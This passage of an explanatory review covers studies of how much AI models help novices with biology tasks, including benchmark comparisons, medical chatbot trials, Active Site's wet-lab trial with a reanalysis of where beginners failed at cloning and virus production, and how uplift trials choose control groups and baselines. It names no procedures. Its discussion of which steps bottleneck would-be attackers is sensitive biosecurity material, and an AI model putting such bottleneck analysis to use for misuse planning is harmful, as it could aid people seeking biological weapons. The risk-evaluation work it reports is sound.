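A value above 1 means that the combination scored higher than either did alone. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, S was about 0.51, so the novices got roughly half as much right as the models did without them. On LAB-Bench it was about 0.70. These novices had the full text of every question and could have pasted it into the chat, so they should have lost little accuracy in the first two steps of the chain. Most of the loss probably came later, when they chose between answers or replaced a right one with their own.

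On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices scored higher than the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions, but there are simpler explanations. Some participants found these exam questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early because of it. The set had only 18 questions, with one participant for each. The models had also answered from a single prompt, whereas the novices had up to four hours, the web and several models to compare. Letting the model search the web and try repeatedly would have made the comparison fairer.

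Long-Form Virology was the only set with no gain. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper, so the task mostly required reading it, and a model good at finding literature had less to add. Only about 15 people attempted the problem, too few to detect a moderate effect. The novices' scores can't fairly be compared with the models' on this set, because two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and scored zero on those. The instructions for participants also omitted a section worth three of the ten marks for one part, so the novices and the models were marked on different criteria.

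### How the novices used the answers

Zhang and colleagues had a language model label participants' notes to get some idea of how they treated the models' advice. By its count, 80.5% of participants with AI asked for a direct answer at some point, 83.1% tried to verify something a model had told them, and 51.9% were unsure which model to believe when comparing answers. The novices relied on the AI but also questioned it, and those who deferred more tended to score higher.

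Deferring more may not have caused the better scores, since people probably defer more readily on questions where the models give the same answer, and models tend to get those questions right. But the finding is consistent with the comparison with the models alone. If a model is right twice as often alone as a user is with its help, the user is rejecting many correct answers or changing them to wrong ones.

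The novices were overconfident with or without AI. When they said they were 100% sure, participants with AI averaged about 45% accuracy and controls about 35%. AI therefore made people's confidence a slightly better guide to their accuracy, but it also made them more confident overall. A novice attacker who felt certain of a plan would still be wrong more often than right, and would have little reason to check it.

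The study has other limits. Most questions had only two participants each. Some of the "novices" had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which probably made them better than average at getting help. But participants earned $28 or $50 an hour with no bonus for correct answers, and someone intending harm would presumably try harder. The study also used models from 2025, so it doesn't show how much novices would benefit from improvements since then.

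### Medical advice for lay people

Medicine offers a harmless version of the same problem, because patients also use chatbots on matters they don't understand well. An Oxford-led trial by Bean and colleagues (2025) asked lay people to assess medical cases with a chatbot's help. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy was about 95% when the models received the written case directly, and about 35% when lay people had to describe it. It attributes most of the drop to incomplete or garbled information from the users. The trial predates the current generation of models, but a better model would still lack the missing details unless it asked for them.

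Breda and colleagues tested whether a chatbot identifies users' conditions more accurately when it asks them for more information. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described real symptoms to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four kept asking for more information before giving a final list of likely conditions. The four questioning versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led version, when scored against diagnoses that users had received from a clinician. It made no significant difference whether the chatbot followed the standard questions that doctors learn or chose its own.

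Changing the chatbot's instructions can therefore avoid much of the loss in the early steps, without a more capable model. An evaluation that tests a chatbot in its default form could understate what the same model would offer if told to interview its user. However, the trial scored only the chatbot's list of conditions and did not test the later steps. A patient with a correct list may still disbelieve it or do the wrong thing.

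Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, isolated one of those later steps. In March 2024 they showed 600 people in Germany a description of a real patient's symptoms and asked whether the case called for emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Participants then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and answered again. They didn't chat with either system, so nobody could ask a bad question or forget a symptom. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but stayed about the same with ChatGPT (54.8% before the advice and 54.2% after).

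Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used the two systems. Some disliked ChatGPT's generic replies and wanted to know how certain its answers were. Some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. When a recommendation contradicted what they already believed, they tended to treat the case as more urgent and go to a doctor. That is sensible for a patient, but people with criminal plans can't easily consult a professional when they have doubts.

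In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, patients and carers in Beijing who helped design the chatbot said that starting a conversation and correcting the chatbot's errors were among their main difficulties.

People with some training do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model named the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, 85.3% of the students with the model got it right and none of the others did. Medical students know which findings to mention and can tell whether an explanation makes sense, so they make fewer mistakes than a lay person would when describing a case to the model and judging its answer. If the same is true of misuse, a trial with beginners will understate what AI adds for people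 who know a little.

However, experts using an AI don't necessarily score higher than the AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, found no significant difference between doctors with an AI assistant and the AI by itself. The estimate was imprecise, so a substantial difference in either direction remains possible.

### What hundreds of other experiments found

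In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared scores using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores measured in standard deviations.

On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. Giving the task to the stronger of the two would therefore have produced better results than having them work together.

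The result depended on which of the two was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same design for different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Their explanation is that people can tell when to overrule the AI at tasks they are good at, but not at tasks they are bad at.

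People using an AI can rely on it too much or too little. Over-reliance means accepting the AI's suggestion without seeking or considering other information, and so adopting its errors. Under-reliance means ignoring good suggestions, often from a general dislike of automation. The same person can do both within an hour, and an average score doesn't show which one lowered performance.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, and in about 85% of the comparisons people were choosing from a fixed set of options. The few comparisons in which people created something, such as text or an image, leaned towards synergy, though not significantly, which gave some reason to hope that chatbots would make better partners. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) checked this in *AutoAnalysis* with 420 papers, all on generative AI, which AI agents found, read and coded. The pattern barely changed,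 with people using AI beating people alone by 0.53 and falling short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers still don't test the AI by itself. Removing outliers reduces the shortfall to 0.20. The review also includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models it covers are probably well behind current ones. The most useful new finding is that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This comes from an exploratory analysis, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that a user who lets the AI do what it is good at, and does the rest themselves, may get more from it than someone who reviews every answer it gives.

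None of these experiments involved people trying to cause harm. Vaccaro and colleagues warn in their position paper that findings from harmless tasks don't readily carry over to misuse, partly because safety researchers care about the most determined attacker and these averages describe typical users.

### Wasted answers or reasonable doubt

Two explanations could account for why people with AI score lower than the AI alone. The model may have given good answers that its users failed to use. Or the users may have had good reason to doubt a model that is often wrong, and lost points by doubting it when it was right. If the first explanation is correct, uplift will rise as people learn to use AI, whereas if the second is correct, it will rise mainly as models become more reliable.

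Some simple algebra shows when doubt is reasonable. Let the model be right with probability a and the user, working alone, with probability h. Suppose the user rejects a fraction w of the model's wrong answers and a fraction f of its right ones, and falls back on their own answer each time. If the user is equally likely to be right whether or not the model is, checking beats accepting everything only when

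(1 − a) × w × h > a × f × (1 − h)

The left side is what the user gains by correcting the model, and the right side is what they lose by overruling it when it was right. With a model that is right 90% of the time and a novice who is right 20% of the time, a novice who catches all the model's mistakes still scores lower than the model alone if they reject more than 3% of its correct answers. With a model that is right 60% of the time and a user who is right 55% of the time, a user who catches all the mistakes can reject up to 81% of the correct answers and still score higher than the model alone.

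The medical evidence from 2024 looks more like the second case. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. Language models were right in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and lay people in 47.3% to 62.4%. Someone who couldn't tell where in that range their chatbot fell had little reason to give up their own opinion, so the people who read ChatGPT's advice and didn't improve may have acted reasonably.

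In 2026 it was still reasonable to doubt an AI's answers to some questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of the health chatbot OpenAI launched that January. The chatbot recommended less urgent care than patients needed in 52% of emergencies, although it recognised classic ones such as strokes. Its advice also shifted, usually towards less urgent care, when the description mentioned friends or family playing down the symptoms. The chatbot was repeating a mistake in the description, so it might not have corrected users who misjudged their own symptoms.

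The Scale AI and SecureBio results mostly support the first explanation. On two of the sets, the models were right far more often than the novices using them, which is where overruling a model does the most harm. The novices couldn't have known this because nobody showed them the models' scores, so their caution was understandable but mistaken. Doubt was better founded in Active Site's laboratory trial, where the models often gave the beginners wrong advice.

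Misuse evaluators have to distinguish these cases because they lead to different forecasts. An attacker can learn within days to trust a model more, or to have it ask the questions. If that happens, a trial whose participants second-guessed a strong model will have underestimated the danger. But trusting the model more won't help an attacker if the model is wrong. Researchers can tell which case occurred by grading the model's replies in the transcripts separately from the participants' final answers. If the model gave the right answer and the participant submitted something else, the model could have helped more than the trial measured.

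## From AI advice to finished laboratory work

Active Site kept its participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, so other researchers could later check the models' advice and what the beginners did next. The trial had found no significant gain in finished work, and people disagreed about why. Some thought it confirmed that practical skill can't come from a chatbot, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough yet. The notebooks provide considerable support for the second explanation but don't rule out the first.

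### How the trial worked

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had already published hands-on laboratory studies. Hong and colleagues describe such studies as rare, and as either short or limited to at most ten participants. For Active Site's trial, they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates. About half had a background in biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 and had 39 four-hour sessions, in which everyone worked alone.

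The participants attempted five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), getting cells to produce a virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core tasks, because someone making a virus from its genetic sequence would need all three. The virus in the trial was harmless and couldn't replicate by itself.

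Participants knew what they had to produce, but they had to find a method themselves and pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat each task as often as they liked. Staff taught them safety but not technique, and gave everyone four hours of training in using AI models before random assignment.

The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and read discussion forums but not post on them. The AI group had all of that plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The AI group got GPT-5 two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, so for the first six weeks they relied on older models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them, because the samples carried only code names and arrived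 in mixed batches.

### What the two groups finished

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's summary for general readers, gives the success rates for each task. Here they stand next to the rates for the core tasks together:

| Task | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
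| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The bottom row shows the primary outcome, which the team had registered in advance. Luck affects this row most because only nine people in the whole trial completed all three core tasks. One or two lucky participants could have changed which group came out ahead.

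The benefit from AI was clearest in cell culture, although the gap of 13.6 percentage points just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger and significant, with 79.7% of the AI group succeeding against 62.5% of the internet group (P = 0.025). This second comparison is less reliable because it excludes people who dropped out, and those who stayed in one group may have differed from those who stayed in the other. The AI group also needed fewer attempts and less time. Half of its members had succeeded after about 31 days, compared with about 45 days for the internet group.

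The cloning results are harder to interpret. In the AI group, 28.6% of participants made at least one of the two required DNA constructs to a slightly looser standard, compared with 23.7% of the internet group. But slightly fewer AI-group participants than internet-group participants finished the task, which required both constructs without errors.

The same pattern appears when Hong and colleagues break the tasks into smaller steps. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step. The exception was the final step of cloning. These results are far from 21 separate pieces of evidence, because people who get ahead early in a task are likely to be ahead at later steps too. In an analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.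 That is decent evidence of some help, particularly with getting started.

Most of the individual tasks had too few successes to measure AI's effect precisely, so the team also combined the results from all five in a statistical model. For a typical task of this kind, the team estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success by 1.42. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the model's assumptions hold. If 20% of beginners could manage a task using the internet, a 1.42-fold effect would raise that to about 28%. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%.

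The same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, even though fewer people in the AI group completed them, because it also uses that group's better results in individual tasks. These estimates are sensible, but they deserve less weight than the result the team had committed to in advance, because the team added this analysis in response to how few people had finished. The upper limit is probably the most useful part. AI models from mid-2025 are unlikely to have made beginners three times as successful at a typical task.

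### How the beginners used the models

People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models. The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text). Two in five people in the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model work out why an experiment has failed.

Heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, which makes it harder to argue that the trial would have found a large effect if everyone had used the models more. The extra help may still have been useful, since people who are stuck have more reason to ask questions. The result also doesn't show whether using the models better would have helped, and Hong and colleagues suggest that four hours of training may not have been enough.

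In the second and eighth weeks, the researchers asked both groups for their views of the models. By the end, the AI group believed less strongly that the models were helping them, while the internet group had become more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so the difficulty of the work doesn't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the AI group had run into the models' mistakes, while the internet group was only guessing at how much the models would help.

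The AI group may have become slightly too pessimistic, given that they were ahead at nearly every step, but they had reason to complain. The models could give usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Participants with AI first requested cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

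### What forecasters had expected

In a companion study, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions) predicted, on average, that 12.0% of the internet group and 27.0% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In a trial of this size, that would have meant about 9 people without AI and 21 with it, but the actual numbers were 5 without AI and 4 with it.

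The forecasters therefore underestimated how hard the work was and overestimated how much AI would help. The team had been even more optimistic. It had used simulations based on pilot work to plan the trial around success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. But cell culture turned out to be much easier for beginners than the team had expected.

The trial contradicts the forecast difference between the groups' success rates, but not the forecast ratio. The forecasters expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group. But the forecast also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the confidence interval for the ratio (upper limit 2.62). When hardly anyone succeeds, even doubling the success rate adds only a few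 percentage points. So the trial is good evidence that AI didn't enable large numbers of beginners to complete the work, but it doesn't rule out that AI doubled a small chance of success.

Luca Righetti, another of the senior authors, wrote about the reaction for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. He says the result surprised most of the domain experts and superforecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. He also values the trial for measuring what beginners can do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a later trial found a gain of 15 points, readers could now compare it with that baseline.

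After the trial, it was reasonable to lower estimates of the risk from mid-2025 models. Whether the lower estimates should also apply to later models depends on why the beginners failed. Better models would make little difference if the beginners had good advice and couldn't carry it out, but if the advice was bad, the next release might correct it.

### What the notebooks revealed

Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, went through the records in November 2026 to find out. They began with cloning because part of it is done entirely at a computer. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and decide how to join them. A model with enough information should have been able to help with both decisions, and the notebooks showed what participants chose.

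In the original data, nearly everyone appeared to pass this step. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for cloning, and 56 of them were coded as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to finish. On those figures, 44 people knew what to use but failed at the laboratory bench, which would make lack of practical skill by far the biggest obstacle.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, and the correct ones were only some of them. Someone who orders the right piece along with several wrong ones hasn't shown that they know which to use. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked at what each participant actually combined in their last attempt. Their recount divides the AI group as follows:

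| What happened in cloning | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces with the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method but didn't finish | 17 |
| Finished | 12 |

Thirty-one people ended up with a combination or method that couldn't have worked, however good their technique. The number who could have failed through poor technique alone drops from 44 to 17.

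A wrong choice in a notebook doesn't prove that a model caused it, because people can ignore good advice. The transcripts connect these choices to the models' advice, which was frequently incorrect. The users may also have contributed to the errors. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed poorly when given low-quality prompts, and beginners who don't know which details matter are likely to write such prompts. This helps explain how models with excellent benchmark scores could fail to help people with a problem that required no laboratory work.

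### Reading the 41% figure

If only the 29 people with a workable combination and method could have succeeded, the 12 successes are a success rate of 41%. The original coding implied 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues write that success at the hands-on stage "could be as high as 41%", and there are good reasons to treat this as the top of the range.

They point out that nobody knows how the people who chose the wrong materials would have done with the right ones. Choosing correctly probably took some care and understanding, and careful people may also be better at lab work. If so, those who chose wrongly might have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with the right materials.

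Counting only the last attempt may also raise the figure. Suppose a participant chose the right pieces, made a mistake at the bench, blamed the choice of pieces, and switched to others. The recount would classify that person as having chosen wrongly, although the original problem was poor technique. Each such case removes a bench failure from the calculation and makes hands-on success look more common.

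Bad advice from a model about a later step, rather than clumsiness, may have stopped the 17 people who chose correctly but didn't finish. Some may have come close, since about 22 people in the AI group made at least one of the two constructs to the looser standard, nearly twice as many as finished the task.

As a rough calculation, if everyone in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished cloning. That is 32% of the AI group, twice the actual share and well above the internet group's 18%. Even under this generous assumption, not many beginners would have completed all three core tasks, because only 18% of the AI group managed virus production. But people would probably have talked about the trial differently, since AI would have seemed to help with every task.

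### The same questions with 2026 models

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared advice from 2025 and 2026 models. The newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back. For example, a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong way to join them, but a 2026 model got both right. The newer models were also much more reliable with poorly written prompts, which may matter even more to beginners than accuracy on well-written ones.

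This is strong evidence that the advice has improved, but weaker evidence about finished laboratory work. In a real trial, participants would still have to believe the better advice and carry it out, and their next questions would differ from those in the old transcripts. The newer models would also have to be right about the many problems that arise at the bench, which users may describe inaccurately. Still, one source of failure in 2025 is now much less of an obstacle, and anyone citing the trial as evidence about current models should account for that.

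### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who find the trial reassuring often argue that a chatbot can describe a technique but can't give anyone the tacit knowledge needed to carry it out, such as manual skill or an experienced eye.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers very different abilities. Some tacit knowledge is physical, such as a steady hand with a pipette. Some is judgement that an expert could write down but usually doesn't, and some is held only by a team as a whole, because its members know different things. For security, they think it matters more how long each ability takes to learn and whether an attacker needs it.

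Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without. Learning to follow a whole protocol reliably, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to different equipment or conditions, or to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented, can take years. They accept that these last two abilities are a real barrier, because learning them usually requires mentors and long practice, but they claim that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only the basic abilities.

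Jia and colleagues support the claim about basic skills with examples of how many people have them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, enter the iGEM competition in engineered biology each year. Teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. They add that training material is easy to find and that many protocols still work when the user makes mistakes.

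These examples show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. They are weaker evidence that someone could learn it alone, because most students and competition teams have teachers to correct mistakes on the spot, which a lone attacker would lack. The amateurs working at home are closer to a lone attacker's situation, but nobody knows how many others tried and gave up.

Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, is more sceptical that having instructions leads to a working virus. He told Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent isn't as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. By then the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that leading models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. Imperiale's objection applies even if those protocols are correct, because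 delicate experiments fail and whoever runs them has to work out why.

Active Site's trial produced evidence for both sides. The team had expected cell culture to be hard because it relies on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Over half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or a chatbot. The pipetting results also fit the view of Jia and colleagues. Most people mastered pipetting, typically within a few days, although the internet group needed a median of eight attempts.

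The results on the harder tasks fit Imperiale's view better. After eight weeks, more than four in five participants in each group hadn't completed cloning or virus production, even with equipment and supplies provided. The recount shows that wrong choices, often made after bad advice, explain a good part of the AI group's trouble with cloning. The recount doesn't explain the low success rate in virus production, or why more than half of the people who made the right choices in cloning still failed.

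Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn sterile technique and similar skills better by watching than by reading. This counts against the idea that a text-based chatbot can replace practical instruction. It offers little reassurance, though, because anyone can watch the videos, and an attacker could learn the movements from YouTube and use a model for everything else.

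Reasoning ability seems to have mattered as well as manual skill. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of succeeding at cell culture, while earlier biology experience made no detectable difference. However, the team gave the reasoning test at the end, so people who had already left didn't take it, and nobody in the trial started with much biology experience. Still, the finding is consistent with beginners struggling partly because they had to work out what to do, and a more accurate model could help most with that.

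The main remaining disagreement is about what an attacker needs. Jia and colleagues say that basic skills are enough for the simplest path to misuse. They have good reason not to describe that path in public, but this makes the claim hard for outsiders to check. Mak also worked on the reanalysis of the trial, so the two publications aren't fully independent.

The number of people who might try also matters. Five of the 76 beginners who had only the internet completed every core task. A barrier that stops 93% of people over eight weeks is serious, but it would protect much less well against many determined people with more time. On this evidence, lack of practical skill probably slows most beginners considerably, but it is too unreliable to be the main reason for thinking a model is safe.

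### Testing newer models in the laboratory

The trial made some parts of an attacker's job easier than they would really be. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, split the work into separate tasks, and simplified cloning. Participants didn't have to obtain supplies without attracting attention or turn the separate results into one working product, so success in the trial doesn't show that someone could carry out a whole project. It's less clear how the simplifications affected the measured benefit of AI, because models might have been particularly useful for the planning that the trial left out.

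Other features of the trial probably made AI look less useful than it could be. Writing for METR, Righetti notes that such a trial measures a model's abilities combined with its users' skill at drawing them out, and that many participants may be slow to learn. Outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more helpful. He doesn't claim to know whether trials like this one overstate or understate the danger on balance. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, for much the same reasons.

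In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote that future studies with more advanced models could find greater uplift. Active Site has committed to repeating and refining its method, and suggests extending it to people with more training, such as PhD students.

In late 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant both to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, so only some of the money will probably go to testing for misuse.

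Active Site's trial would be worth repeating with current models. If bad advice mainly held the beginners back, cloning should improve the most, because the AI group did no better than the internet group there in 2025. If cloning success stayed near 16% even though participants now chose the right materials, a lack of practical skill would be the better explanation.

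## Comparison groups and how they break down

Anyone who repeats Active Site's trial with current models will have to decide what the control group may use. In 2025 the team gave that group internet access but blocked AI, although search engines already put AI summaries above their results. With a different control group, the same AI group would have shown a different uplift. The comparison can also go wrong after the trial starts, for instance if people in the control group use a chatbot despite the rules.

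### People alone, AI alone and people with AI

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions in their position paper. In the first, people or teams work without AI but with the search engines and documents they would normally have. In the second, the model attempts the same tasks alone. In the third, people work with the model through the interface that real users would have.

Comparing people with AI to people alone gives the uplift. Comparing people with AI to the AI alone shows whether the user added anything to the model's work or got in its way. Comparing the AI alone to people alone shows whether someone would do better by handing over the whole task. These invented scores, for the share of tasks completed, show why a trial needs all three:

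| Case | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 45% | Uplift and synergy |
| B | 20% | 60% | 60% | Uplift, probably from relaying the model's answers |
| C | 20% | 60% | 35% | Uplift, but users waste much of the model's help |
| D | 50% | 30% | 50% | No uplift |

Without the AI-alone condition, case C looks less worrying than case A, because the uplift is 15 points instead of 25. But an attacker in case C who learned to trust the model could reach 60%, which is more than anyone manages in case A.

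Equal scores, as in case B, don't prove that people copied the model. They may have corrected some of its mistakes and introduced just as many of their own, so researchers would have to check the transcripts. Copying is no less dangerous than real collaboration, since someone who copies a working answer can still use it. But the difference affects how researchers should test the next model. If users only pass on what the model writes, a cheap test of the model alone will predict their results fairly well.

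AI can't be tested alone on hands-on laboratory work unless it can control the equipment, so Active Site could have tested the models alone only on the planning. Testing AI alone is easier for hacking. RAND's researchers later ran AI agents on the challenges from their human trial, but with newer models than the participants had used. The agents did better both because no novices were involved and because the models had improved.

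Some researchers test the same people without AI and then with it, so that they need fewer participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights that partly used this design. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used an unreleased model from the start, another worked without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

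Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model. Revising usually improves a plan, so the measured gain combines the model's help with the benefit of extra time. This matters most for the chemical plans, where the study found a gain in operational quality only after revision. It matters less for the radiological plans, the only ones to meet the study's full standard for uplift, because people who used the model from the start also did better there. Inviting the no-model group back to revise their plans without the model would have separated the two effects.

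### What the control group may use

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described very different control groups. Some studies allow only basic internet search, while others provide alternative software or even human experts. Suppose that 40% of the people with a new model complete a task. The uplift then depends on who they are compared with, as these invented figures show:

| What the control group may use | Control group's success | Uplift | What the comparison measures |
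|---|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | 10% | +30 points (4 times) | How much AI adds overall |
| Today's search, with AI built in | 20% | +20 points (2 times) | How much the model adds to what most people now get by default |
| The best older or open-weight model | 32% | +8 points (1.25 times) | How much the model adds to AI that attackers can already get |
| A human expert to consult | 50% | −10 points (0.8 times) | Whether the model can replace an expert adviser |

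Blocking AI for the control group gives the cleanest comparison and helps a government that wants to know how much AI has increased the danger. It is also increasingly artificial, because an attacker has no reason to avoid AI. Allowing ordinary internet search is more realistic but harder to keep constant, since search companies can change their AI features at any time. Control groups in two trials a few months apart might both be described as having "internet search" but have used quite different tools.

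Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot control it. Comparing a new model with the best open-weight models helps a company work out what withholding the new model would achieve. This comparison is also the most likely to make a dangerous model look harmless, because the control group may already be getting dangerous help from the open-weight model. A human expert is a much tougher comparison, but a model that falls short of one can still greatly help the many people who have no expert to ask.

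Gupta and colleagues defined uplift as the gain over "other publicly available research or tools" and gave their control group a traditional search engine. But open-weight models are publicly available too, so the same definition would have justified a far stronger control group. One practitioner made a similar point to Paskov and colleagues about studies of the coding assistant Copilot. Programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, so its measured benefit depends on whether the control group keeps autocomplete.

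*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives researchers a template sentence for their main finding, with blanks for the population, the kind of AI access, the comparison and the study period. Researchers who use it to report that AI "doubles success" have to say what the doubling is relative to.

### A baseline that rises every year

Paskov and colleagues distinguish the control condition, the comparison group within one study, from the baseline, the reference point for comparing uplift between studies or over time. If the baseline rises with each new generation of AI, a large total increase can go unnoticed because each step is small. Suppose a beginner has a 5% chance of completing some dangerous project with pre-chatbot tools, and the best models of the next four years raise this to 12%, 19%, 26% and 33%. A company that acts only when a new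 model adds at least 10 points to the previous year's figure would not act in any of those years, even though the chance rose more than sixfold. One practitioner called this the "boiling frog" problem.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses fixed years as baselines. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The criteria for which risks the company tracks also give 2021 as an example, next to the phrase "without access to frontier AI". OpenAI evidently uses 2021 to mean the time before powerful chatbots. For its threshold on speeding up AI research, it compares its researchers' output with their output in 2024.

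Because OpenAI defines uplift relative to 2021, it can't call a new model safe just because it barely improves on the last one. But nobody can give a control group the internet of 2021. Researchers can block chatbots and AI summaries, as Active Site did, but participants will still find papers, videos and AI-written pages that appeared later, and may remember things that chatbots taught them. Such a control group probably does somewhat better than one from 2021 would have, so a trial would slightly understate uplift by OpenAI's definition. It could overstate uplift if people have become worse at searching without AI.

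A fixed baseline date also becomes less informative over time. Once one model has clearly passed the threshold, nearly every later model will pass it too, and the comparison no longer shows which releases add danger. OpenAI considers competitors' releases separately. If another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the other developer. OpenAI therefore classifies a model against the 2021 baseline, but competitors' releases can affect the safeguards it applies. This division is sensible because a model doesn't become less capable when a rival releases a similar one.

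OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, is less consistent. Its second tier for these weapons keeps the 2021 baseline, but its lowest tier includes models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines" and gives no date. A model that adds little to 2026 search engines but a lot to 2021 tools fits both tiers. OpenAI would presumably apply the higher one, but giving a date in both tiers would remove the doubt.

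A 2021 baseline is reasonable for judging whether AI has made an attack easier, but poor for judging what a particular release changes. Ideally a trial would have two control groups, one without AI and one with the best open-weight model, but that is expensive. Active Site calculated that it needed about 75 people per group, so a second control group would have increased the number of participants by half.

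### Validity and the practitioner interviews

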